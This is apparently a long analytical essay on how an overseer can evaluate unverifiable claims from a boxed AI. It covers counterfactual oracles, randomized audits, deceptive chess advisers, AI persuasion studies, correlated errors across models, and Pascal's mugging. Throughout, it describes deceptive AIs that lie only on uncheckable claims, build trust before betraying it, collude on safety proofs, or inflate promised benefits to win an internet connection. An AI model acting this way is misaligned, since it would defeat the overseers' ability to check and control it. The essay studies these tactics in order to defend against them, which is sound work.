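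Passing a consistency check will probably mean less as models improve. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs, but do far better when they can reason at length and run code. A very capable AI should find it easy to keep its answers consistent, including false ones chosen to mislead the overseer.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Waiting for the outcome is a fair test only if the forecast doesn't affect it. A published warning about a bank, for example, can make its customers withdraw their money. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) list this effect, which they call performativity, among the fundamental problems with using an AI as an oracle.

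Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing if customers stay calm. If the AI publishes a figure above 50%, they panic, and the chance rises to 99%. The AI can then publish either 10% or 99%, and either will be accurate once people have read it. But the expected Brier score is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, because the panic makes the outcome easier to predict. An AI that optimizes only its score would publish 99%, making the bank almost certain to fail. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, since the proof that honesty scores best applies only when the forecast doesn't change the true chance.

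A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 40% chance of failing, or 1% if the government rescues it, and the government rescues any bank that the AI gives more than a 20% chance of failing. No published forecast for this bank can be accurate, because a figure above 20% leads to a rescue that lowers the chance to 1%, while a figure of 20% or less leaves it at 40%.

The overseer therefore can't grade a public warning by its outcome. If the bank fails, the AI may have foreseen the failure or caused it. If the bank survives, the warning may have been a false alarm or may have saved the bank.

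Keeping the forecast secret until the outcome is known would solve the problem, but then nobody could act on it. Asking only about events the answer can't influence, such as eclipses, would also work, but it would rule out many of the questions people most want advice on.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle separates the answers that people read from the answers that count towards the AI's score. The overseer asks about something that a machine can measure later, such as whether the bank has failed by a certain date. After the AI answers, but before anyone can see the answer, a random device has a small probability of "erasing" it, which means that people never see it.

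Usually the device doesn't erase it. The AI then gets a reward of zero, the system shuts it down, and only afterwards do people read the answer. If the device does erase the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the AI according to a proper scoring rule. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the device erased the answer and 0 if it didn't. The AI gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is zero whenever it has any. To get the highest expected reward, it should give the answer that would be best if nobody read it. For the bank that customers might abandon in a panic, the answer is 10%.

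Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the predictions people read, because it had learned to predict what companies would earn if no one read the prediction. A network rewarded for accuracy on published predictions would have learned to predict 10.5 for that company, and the company would then have earned 10.5.

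Scoring so few answers makes the method slow. If the device erases 1% of answers, the overseer needs about 5,000 questions to get the 50 scored answers needed to tell 70% from 50%. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 120,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the overseer to put many questions into one session and erase all the answers together, but this doesn't change the average number of questions needed. Erasing 20% of answers would reduce the 5,000 questions to 250, but the overseer would lose one answer in five, perhaps including a warning that could have saved lives.

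The overseer must also remember that the AI is forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. A 40% chance that the bank will fail is the chance of failure without the warning, which is useful for deciding whether to rescue the bank. But once the government has acted on the forecast, the bank's survival doesn't show whether 40% was right, so only the erased answers can count towards the AI's record.

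If the device erases an answer, the overseer must not ask another oracle the same question. The first AI might foresee this and predict what would happen after people read the second AI's answer. It would then be describing a world in which people had read a forecast, and the self-fulfilling prophecy could return.

### Objections to the design

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI can't manipulate the automatic scorer. Critics object that this only moves the problem from the overseer to the scorer. The overseer now needs a scorer that can withstand a superintelligent AI, but can't read the erased answers to see whether the AI has attacked it. Defenders reply that the scorer can be much simpler than a person, since it may only have to compare two numbers. This reply is good for a yes-or-no question about a bank, but weaker if the scorer has to judge a long essay.

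The design also fails if the AI cares about anything beyond its score on the current question. An AI that wanted later copies of itself to get high scores could use the answers people do read to persuade them to release it. Defenders answer that developers should build the AI to care only about the current question, but they admit this may be hard to ensure. Mattsson and colleagues ask more generally why such a capable AI would not try to change the arrangement or escape.

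Other critics worry about how the AI would learn. At a 1% erasure rate, it would receive a reward of zero 99 times out of 100 however good its answers were, so it might learn very slowly or learn the wrong lesson. While trying out random answers, it might also produce a message that persuades someone to release it. Defenders suggest training the AI beforehand and skipping the learning step whenever people read its answer. They also think an AI is extremely unlikely to produce such a message by chance.

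Asking for long texts creates a stranger problem. Suppose the overseer asks what next year's most widely read article on AI safety will say. If a hostile AI would write that article in the world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, an accurate oracle will give the overseer the hostile AI's text today. Asking only for a probability leaves much less room for such a message, and asking only about the near future gives a hostile AI less time to appear.

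The random erasures do have one clear advantage over an ordinary test. The AI has to answer before the device chooses which answers to score, so it can't be careful only on the answers that will be scored.

### Forecasts with an "if"

People often want advice in the form of conditional forecasts. The AI might say that the bank has a 5% chance of failing if the regulator lends it money and a 40% chance if the regulator doesn't. The regulator can do only one of these, so one of the forecasts will never have an outcome. Paleka and colleagues give such questions a third possible result, "None". The overseer can still check whether that forecast is consistent with others, but waiting won't show whether it was right.

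A dishonest AI could take advantage of this. If it wanted the bank to go without a loan, it could claim that a loan would raise the chance of failure to 90%. The regulator would then refuse the loan, and the false forecast would never count against the AI.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the AI is honest. Suppose a loan halves a bank's chance of failing, from 40% to 20% if the bank is weak and from 2% to 1% if it is strong. If the regulator lends only to weak banks, 20% of the banks with loans fail and 2% of those without. An AI that doesn't know which banks are weak could correctly forecast that a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the regulator lends to it and a 2% chance if it doesn't. A reader who took the difference for the effect of a loan would wrongly conclude that loans make banks more likely to fail.

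The regulator could solve both problems by sometimes deciding at random. If a coin toss determined which banks got loans, both groups would contain as many weak banks as strong ones, on average. About 10.5% of the banks with loans would fail, compared with 21% of those without, which correctly shows that a loan halves the risk. There would also be outcomes to check both kinds of forecast against.

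Instead of tossing a coin for every bank, the regulator could make the choice it prefers 99% of the time and the opposite choice 1% of the time, at random. The overseer would then divide each score by the probability of the choice that led to it, so a score for the unlikely choice would be multiplied by 100. On average, the AI would be scored as if both forecasts had been tested, and it could no longer improve its expected score by frightening the regulator away from a loan. But as with the erasures, getting 50 scores for the unlikely choice would take about 5,000 decisions.

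Armstrong and O'Rourke apply similar reasoning to their own designs. Asking a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the device erases the answer. For choosing between research projects, they suggest funding both the AI's choice and a randomly chosen project, and rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice does.

Randomising can't show what would have happened to a particular bank if the regulator had made the other choice. It also requires the regulator to be willing to do either. If the AI warns that a loan would set off a national panic, the regulator can test the warning only by sometimes making the loan anyway. If the regulator would always overrule the random device and refuse the loan, the AI can make the warning as alarming as possible without risking its score.

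Randomising hardly helps when people make a decision only once. A government could toss a coin to decide whether to allow heritable changes to human genes, but it would get one outcome, perhaps decades later, and the forecast for the other choice would never be scored.

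## Whether a good record or a good argument supports an unchecked claim

Most of what people know comes from what others tell them, which philosophers call testimony. People rely on their parents and a registrar even for their own date of birth. An overseer who can't check a boxed AI's claim might accept it in the same way, because the AI has been right before, it argues well, or other AIs agree with it.

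### When a hearer may take someone's word

David Hume argued in 1748 that people should believe witnesses only because, in their experience, witnesses are usually right. Philosophers call this view reductionism. On this view, a traveller trusts a railway timetable for the same reason as a barometer, because it has been accurate before, and should stop trusting it if it becomes inaccurate.

Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764. He thought people are born with tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, so they should trust a report unless they have a reason to doubt it. Children would learn almost nothing if they waited for evidence that their parents were reliable. C. A. J. Coady also defended trust as the default in his 1992 book *Testimony*, partly because he thought nobody could carry out Hume's test. People have personally checked only a tiny share of the reports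 they rely on, and most of what they know about the reliability of witnesses comes from other reports.

The reasons Reid and Coady give don't apply to a boxed AI, though both may well be right about people. People have a long history of mostly telling each other the truth, while an AI's habits depend on how its developers trained it. An overseer who boxes an AI presumably also has some reason to doubt it already. Hume's test is also more practical here than Coady suggests, because the overseer can personally check a sample of the AI's claims.

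The AI may also know far more than the overseer about the subject. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how laypeople should decide which rival expert to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by people qualified to judge the rival experts (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their past records.

Credentials and interests don't help much in judging a boxed AI's claims. A certificate of reliability could only summarise tests of the AI, so it is worth no more than those tests. A layperson can find out that a drug company pays a human expert, but an overseer may know only what the developers rewarded in training, not whether the AI learned to want that or something else. That leaves records, arguments and agreement, any of which a dishonest AI could produce on purpose.

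### "I am safe"

The overseer can weigh such evidence with Bayes' rule, as with the laboratory test on the drug molecule. The ratio now compares how probable the evidence is if the AI is honest with how probable it is if the AI is dishonest.

If the overseer asks the AI whether it is safe, a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 when every unsafe AI would also say yes, so it is no evidence of safety. If one unsafe AI in a hundred would admit the truth, a "yes" raises the overseer's confidence that the AI is safe from 80% to 80.2%. Asking still has some use, because a "no" would be much stronger evidence.

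### What a record is worth

Suppose the overseer thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI is honest and a 20% chance that it is an equally capable deceiver. Suppose also that an honest AI would get every checkable answer right. If the deceiver knows which answers the overseer will check, it will get those right too, and lie elsewhere. The overseer should therefore still be 80% sure that the AI is honest after 30 correct answers, or after 30,000.

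The overseer can do better by letting the AI answer first and then choosing at random which claims to audit. If a deceptive AI lies in one claim in ten and can't predict which claims will be audited, its chance of passing 30 audits is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. An honest AI always passes. A clean result therefore raises the odds that the AI is honest from 4 to 1 to about 94 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

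This result depends heavily on how often the deceiver lies:

| A deceiver lies in | Trust after 30 clean audits | Clean audits needed for 99% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 claim in 10 | 99% | 31 |
| 1 claim in 100 | 84% | About 320 |
| 1 claim in 1,000 | 80.5% | About 3,200 |
| Only claims that nobody can check | 80% | No number is enough |

An honest AI also makes mistakes, so one failed audit doesn't prove deceit. If an honest AI gets 1% of claims wrong and a deceiver's claims are false 10% of the time, a single failure in 30 audits raises the overseer's confidence that the AI is honest from 80% to about 86%, because a deceiver would fail three on average. The overseer should still examine the mistake. A misplaced decimal point is less worrying than a false claim that would have given the AI more access.

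The last row of the table is the important one for unchecked claims. The overseer can audit only claims that somebody is able to check, and the AI can often tell which ones those are. For example, anyone can multiply two factors, but nobody can soon measure what a heritable change to human genes will do over a century. A deceptive AI could tell the truth about everything that can be checked and lie freely about the rest.

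The box partly helps with this problem because it keeps the AI from learning what people have discovered since its cutoff. Suppose nobody at the cutoff could test whether a compound harms the liver after ten years of use, but a long study has since tested it. The overseer can ask about the compound without mentioning the study. If a deceptive AI lies because it thinks nobody can check its answer, the overseer may catch it by comparing the answer with the study's results. An honest AI will also get some of these questions wrong, since it hasn't seen the results, so the overseer would need to ask many of them to tell lies from honest errors. This method doesn't work for claims about what the AI will do once it is free, because no study has measured that.

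Even if an AI is honest, its track record supports only claims similar to those already checked. For example, a thousand correct factorisations are no evidence that the AI understands banks.

### Advisers who may want the player to lose

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes practising with AIs that are superhuman only at chess. Before a game, a player receives one AI adviser at random, either a friendly one designed to help her win or a hostile one designed to make her lose. She knows the odds of each kind but not which she has, and hostile advisers are common enough that she would do better to ignore all advice than to follow all of it.

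The hostile adviser has to recommend moves that look good to the player but turn out badly several moves later. If it builds trust with too many strong moves, she may reach a position she can win alone. The friendly adviser may see a winning move that looks absurd to her, and the hostile adviser could say anything the friendly one says in the move's defence.

Miller and colleagues use simpler games with doors to work out when good advice is a reason to trust the adviser. In one, there is a great prize behind one door, a small prize behind another, and nothing behind the rest. The adviser knows where the prizes are. In each of two rounds, it suggests a door and the player opens one. A friendly adviser starts with the great prize. A hostile one never would, because it would be giving the player the great prize for the chance to keep her from the small one. If she finds the great prize, she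 can therefore trust the second suggestion. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of adviser behave differently, as opposed to a pooling equilibrium, where they behave alike and the player can't tell which type she faces.

Suppose there is also a trap behind one of the empty doors. It goes off only if she opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser will give away the great prize to lead her into the trap. If she starts out 80% sure that her adviser is friendly, she is still only 80% sure after finding the great prize. With ten doors, a great prize worth 10, a small prize worth 3 and a trap that loses her 100, following the second suggestion would lose her 17.6 on average (0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 3). Opening one of the other nine doors at random would lose her about 11 on average.

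A record of useful advice deserves more trust when a deceiver would have lost more by giving that advice than it could gain from a later lie. This is another reason to act on unchecked claims only where a mistake would do little harm. If there is nothing to lose, even an adviser that is probably hostile can be worth following. For example, if a prize is behind one of ten doors, there is no trap, and the player has no idea where to look, the player should take the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly is above 10%.

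*Deception Chess* reports a version of the chess game played with human advisers. A player called Alex faced a computer with help from three stronger players, one honest and two secretly trying to make him lose. Alex won, but when he had to name the honest adviser, he put 70% on one of the deceivers. That adviser had given mostly good advice to build trust, and the computer's position collapsed before he could exploit that trust. He had also made up a threat to Alex's queen to talk him out of a strong-looking move, but analysis after the game showed that the threat was real.

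Alex had concentrated on judging the moves and made little effort to work out who was lying. This helped him because he could recognise many good moves that he wouldn't have found himself. In a second game, a beginner who was short of time followed one adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, and lost. He said afterwards that he had been sure this adviser was lying.

Two games between amateurs are weak evidence, and the gap in skill was far smaller than the one between a person and a superintelligent AI. Chess players also usually see the effects of a bad move within minutes, whereas an overseer who follows bad advice about the climate or human genes may not find out for decades.

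### Persuasive arguments

An AI's argument is good evidence for a claim only if the AI would find it harder to argue for a false claim than for a true one. The AI-box game produced only a few conversations, all secret, but researchers have since studied AI persuasion on a large scale.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policies and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AIs moved opinions 4.6 points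 more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

The AIs seem to have won because they made more claims. Unrestricted, they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages about as short and slow as a person's, they made about 12, and were only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against the AI. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

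The effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That decline would come too late to help an overseer who had connected the AI to the internet on the first day.

An overseer might be harder to persuade than these participants, who were giving opinions on policies in paid online surveys, not judging technical claims. But knowing more about the issue helped only slightly. The AIs beat human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about it and by 7.0 points among those who knew less.

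In earlier experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fact-checked 466,769 claims from such conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, but it lowered the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though, because telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

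An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a persuasive argument as a sign of either truth or lying, but should ask for a shorter one. If a conclusion depends on five claims, each with an 81% chance of being accurate, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are accurate is only about 35%. If the AI lists the few claims its conclusion depends on, the overseer can check them. Thirty more supporting facts would mostly make the list harder to get through.

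### Cheap talk with a slightly biased AI

An AI may want something slightly different from what the overseer wants, making it neither friendly nor hostile. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this case in 1982. It is a model of cheap talk, meaning messages that the receiver can't verify and that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff.

Suppose a bank needs a rescue loan of somewhere between 0 and 100 million dollars, with every amount equally likely. The AI has worked out the amount and the overseer hasn't. The overseer wants to lend exactly what the bank needs. The AI wants the loan to be 5 million larger, and the overseer knows this. If x is the amount needed and y the loan, both as fractions of 100 million, the two sides want to make these quantities as small as possible:

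overseer: (y − x)²

AI: (y − x − b)²

Here b is the AI's bias, which is 1/20 for 5 million.

The overseer can't rely on an exact figure from the AI. If the overseer lent whatever amount the AI named, the AI would add 5 million to every figure. If the overseer subtracted 5 million to correct for this, the AI would add 10 million. But the AI can still have reason to report truthfully which of a few broad ranges the amount falls in. The overseer then lends the midpoint of that range.

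For this to work, an AI whose figure lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must not care which one it names. Call the width of the lower range L and that of the upper range U. The two possible loans are then L/2 below the boundary and U/2 above it, and the AI wants a loan b above it. It is indifferent if that point is halfway between the two loans:

(U − L)/4 = b, so U = L + 4b

Each range must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which here is 20 million. At most three ranges fit, running from 0 to about 13 million, 13 to 47 million, and 47 to 100 million. With a fourth, even if the lowest range had no width, the others would need 20, 40 and 60 million, which add up to more than 100 million. So at a bias of 1/20, at most three distinct messages can be informative. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the second range would have to be at least 100 million wide,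 which leaves no room for a first, so the overseer learns nothing from any message.

Three vague messages still reduce the typical error in the loan from about $29 million to about $13 million. But the extra digits in a precise answer add no information. If the AI says the bank needs $41,738,206, the overseer learns at most that the amount is in the middle range.

The model assumes that the overseer knows the AI's bias, which is optimistic. An overseer who has no idea what the AI wants can't tell where the ranges should lie, or whether any exist. The model also always allows an outcome in which the AI sends noise and the overseer ignores it, whatever the bias.

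### Evidence the AI could show

The overseer is much better off if the AI can withhold information but can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that keeping quiet can then count against a speaker. Suppose the overseer knows that an AI has ten signed laboratory results on a molecule and wants the molecule to look as good as possible. The AI will show all ten results if they are all passes, so an overseer who sees fewer than ten passes can conclude that at least one test failed. An AI with nine passes then has a reason to show all nine, so that the overseer doesn't assume it has even fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until the overseer can treat every missing result as a failure.

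This reasoning matters most for what a boxed AI has worked out for itself, since any laboratory results it has came through the overseer, who can look them up. Suppose the AI claims to have a proof that a bank's software is secure but doesn't show it. If the overseer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the AI had a proof, and an AI with a proof would show it 95% of the time, then not being shown one lowers that chance to about 5%.

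Silence is weaker evidence when an honest AI would also have a reason for it. An honest AI might refuse to describe a dangerous virus, even to prove that it understands one. The overseer could then offer to have a single biologist read the description in a locked room. If the AI refuses that too, its excuse is much less convincing. If the AI may have no evidence to give, as with most questions about events after its training cutoff, the overseer can't count its silence as evidence against it.

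### Agreement among several AIs

An overseer could also ask several AIs the same question. Suppose each AI endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and the overseer initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. One endorsement raises that chance to 90%. Three endorsements raise it to about 99.9% if the AIs make their mistakes independently, but only to 90% if they all make the same mistakes.

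Philosophers disagree about the cases in between. Goldman holds that agreement adds nothing when one opinion wholly depends on another. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this isn't true in general. The ratio shows how they can both be partly right. A second AI's agreement adds nothing if it would have repeated the first AI's answer whether or not that answer was true. But even if the second AI learned from the same library, its agreement adds something if it would have been less likely to agree with a false claim than with a true one, for example because it might have noticed a slip in the first AI's arithmetic.

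Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, relies on agreement among AIs to check an especially hard claim, that an AI is safe to release. He would put several very different superintelligent AIs in separate boxes, with no contact with people. They could submit proofs of their own safety to a shared system and judge each other's proofs, but could not see each other's verdicts. The largest set of AIs that usually agree with one another would form the "consistent group", and the system would take as true whatever most of its members accept. An AI would be released once it had a good reputation and enough reputable AIs had accepted its proof.

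Negozio compares this to a professor whose students claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. If the professor asks each student separately which tyre it was, honest students will give the same answer, and liars who haven't prepared probably won't. If honest AIs each err independently on 10% of items, two of them will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on 50%. He proves that slightly over 200 items would then be enough to pick out the honest AIs from a group of ten with 99% certainty.

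The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about dishonest pairs, which is doubtful. Two AIs that both want to see AIs released can each decide, without any contact, to accept every safety proof. They would then agree 100% of the time, more than the honest pair, whereas liars asked to name a tyre may disagree because no tyre is the obvious lie. An AI could also judge honestly for years and lie only about the proof that matters to it. Negozio acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to make the AIs different enough, and that more boxes raise the chance that one of the AIs escapes.

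The theorem also needs honest AIs to make independent mistakes, and today's models don't. Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number. If n answers have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the answers of different models. Thirty such answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by the formula even a million would be worth less than 1.7.

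The correlation appears to be even higher on forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This overstates how many mistakes they share. If two good forecasters give an event a 30% chance and it happens, their errors are identical although neither made a mistake. But the same effect should also raise the correlation between human forecasters, which Spiro puts at only 0.1 to 0.3.

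Newer and better models still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Both that paper and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model had to work out what a teammate believed. A single copy of GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, and a single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell much less, from 16% to 9%. If the three copies of Opus had made independent mistakes, they would all have been wrong only about 0.15% of the time.

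Using AIs from different companies may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. Mixing leading commercial models with models anyone can download gave the most independent information.

Agreement still has some value. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to grade each step. If the models make different mistakes, their wrong answers split the vote and the right answer tends to get the most votes. But sometimes all the models give the same wrong answer, and nobody can detect those cases from how strongly they agree.

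An overseer who controls what goes into each box could try to make the AIs' mistakes more independent, for example by giving two AIs chemistry libraries from different laboratories. Each would have less information than an AI with both libraries, but a misprint in one library wouldn't mislead the AI using the other. This helps with honest errors but not with a dishonest aim that both AIs picked up from the same training method.

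When the AIs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the overseer knows which claims to check. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A lawyer could find out which one by reading the statute, but no vote could show this.

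## Promises of great benefit that cannot be checked

The overseer can't test the AI's promise to stop a pandemic without connecting the AI to the internet, and may be unable to undo the damage if the promise is false. But if the promise is true and the overseer refuses, many people the AI could have saved will die.

### The argument for connecting the AI

Someone in favour of connecting the AI could argue as follows:

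- The promise might be true.
- If it is true, the AI will save millions of lives.
- Connecting the AI therefore has a positive expected value. (To find the expected value, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.)
- People should do whatever has a positive expected value, so the overseer should connect the AI.

The promise might be true, but the AI might also cause a pandemic once it has a connection. A mere possibility is therefore no reason to act, and the overseer has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

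The benefit may also be smaller than it sounds. Suppose the pandemic would kill 50 million people if nobody did anything, and doctors could save 40 million of them without the AI. The AI could then save at most 10 million more. It could also stop the pandemic and then use the connection for something worse. The overseer should count the promise as true only if the AI would stop the pandemic and do no serious harm afterwards.

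The argument that connecting the AI has a positive expected value leaves out the loss if the promise is false. An AI trying to get connected has reason to describe the good outcomes in detail and leave the overseer to think of the bad ones. The argument also overlooks choices other than connecting the AI or refusing. For example, the overseer could ask for a vaccine design and have people make the vaccine.

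### The break-even credence

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Let p be the overseer's credence that the promise is true, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Connecting the AI is better than refusing if

p × B − (1 − p) × L > 0, so p > L ÷ (B + L)

If the benefit and the loss are equal, the overseer should connect the AI only if the promise is more likely true than false. If the benefit is 100 times the loss, about a 1% chance that the promise is true is enough, and if it is a million times the loss, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

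The overseer has to work out the loss L, but the AI chooses the benefit B that it promises. If the overseer's credence stays at one in 1,000, the AI only has to promise a benefit more than 999 times the loss. If the overseer refuses to connect it in return for saving 10 million lives, the AI can offer to cure every disease, and then to give trillions of future people long and happy lives. Each larger offer takes only a few words and lowers the credence needed to justify connecting the AI. So if the overseer's credence doesn't change with the size of the promise, some promise will always be large enough to justify connecting it.

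### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version without infinities. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless you give him five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of powers of 3 with about 7.6 trillion layers. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

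Reasoners who prefer simple hypotheses have trouble with this threat. Solomonoff induction, for example, gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest description is. But 3^^^^3 takes only a few characters to write, so including it in the threat lowers the probability only a little while multiplying the stakes enormously. Yudkowsky worried that a joker could take control of an AI that calculated this way. He would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. With a boxed AI, the AI makes the offer and a person does the calculating.

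In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a conversation between Pascal and an unarmed mugger. The mugger claims he can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has this power and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days for it. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

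The mugger can't fail, because he learns Pascal's credence before he names the reward. An AI doesn't need to ask, since it can name a reward large enough for any credence the overseer is likely to have. It doesn't need to claim magic powers either. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint of beer and supports his request with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

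### Answers to the mugger

In Bostrom's story, Pascal at first sensibly gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of bringing back 100 livres, but a much lower chance of bringing back 20,000, because he doubts the man has that much money. If credence falls at least in proportion to the size of the promise, a bigger promise never has a higher expected value. An overseer who gives a 1% chance to a promise to save 1,000 people would then give at most a 0.001% chance to a promise to save a million. Overseers have good reason to be suspicious of large numbers, because a liar can choose any number, while an honest AI can offer only what it expects to achieve.

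The economist Robin Hanson proposed a strict version called the leverage penalty. If one person's decision determines the fate of a billion people, very few of those people can be the one who decides, so anyone who seems to be in that position should start out very doubtful. According to the Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could rule out claims that are probable enough to take seriously. For example, the campaign to eradicate smallpox saved tens of millions of lives, but a donor who had lowered their estimate of its chance of success in proportion to the lives at stake might have refused to fund it.

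The overseer could instead put a ceiling on how good any outcome can be, which philosophers call a bounded utility function. If the ceiling is 10,000 times the loss from a false promise, an overseer who gives the promise less than about a one in 10,000 chance of being true can refuse whatever the AI offers. But the ceiling also affects ordinary decisions, since an overseer close to it would hardly care whether a policy saved four billion people or eight billion. The ceiling doesn't help against moderate promises either, because if the overseer gives a promise a 10% chance of being true, the benefit only has to be more than nine times the loss to justify accepting.

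Readers of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the possibilities cancel out, since the stranger might kill the people even if he gets the money, or only because he gets it. Another reader replied that people keep their word more often than chance, and Yudkowsky had already pointed out that the probabilities would have to cancel exactly. When the stakes are this large, even a tiny difference between the probabilities decides the result.

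This answer is stronger against a boxed AI, because the possible harm grows with the promised benefit. An AI powerful enough to stop a pandemic everywhere could probably start one too. If an AI that could save a billion people could also kill a billion, B and L are equal, and the threshold stays at 50% however large both become. But benefit and harm may not grow at the same rate, which weakens the answer. Once L includes the death of everyone alive, a promise of trillions of happy future people would raise only B, unless the overseer also counted those people as part of the loss from extinction.

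*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests that there may be a principled reason to ignore the very smallest probabilities, but says that the cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. Whether a risk is ignored also depends on how people divide it up. If a dam could fail in 1,000 separate ways, each with a chance of one in two billion, an engineer who ignored everything below one in a billion would miss a combined chance of about one in two million.

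The same post criticizes how people now call any argument about low probabilities and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. An overseer who gives the pandemic promise a 10% chance isn't facing a Pascal's mugging, so they can't dismiss the promise by pointing to the paradox.

### Shrinking the estimate

Holden Karnofsky proposed another answer in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that donors who choose between charities by rough calculation should adjust every estimate towards what they would have expected without it, and adjust rough estimates most.

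His example is a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews gets only about 3.97 stars, while one with a hundred gets about 4.88.

For a promise, the overseer starts with a prior, which is a range of values that actions of this kind usually have. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the errors in the estimate x also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation e. Then

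adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate X so rough that its error is also X. The formula then gives

X ÷ (X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, so a larger promise is worth less. An overseer who instead gave the estimate of 1,000 a 99.99% chance of being completely wrong would still value it at 0.1 and, with the same discount, would value an estimate of a million at 100.

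The result depends on the shape of the prior. With this bell curve, the chance that an action is worth 10 or more is less than one in 10²³, so an overseer would need overwhelming evidence to believe that an action was worth that much. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates, but denied that either a normal or a log-normal prior suits the mugger's case.

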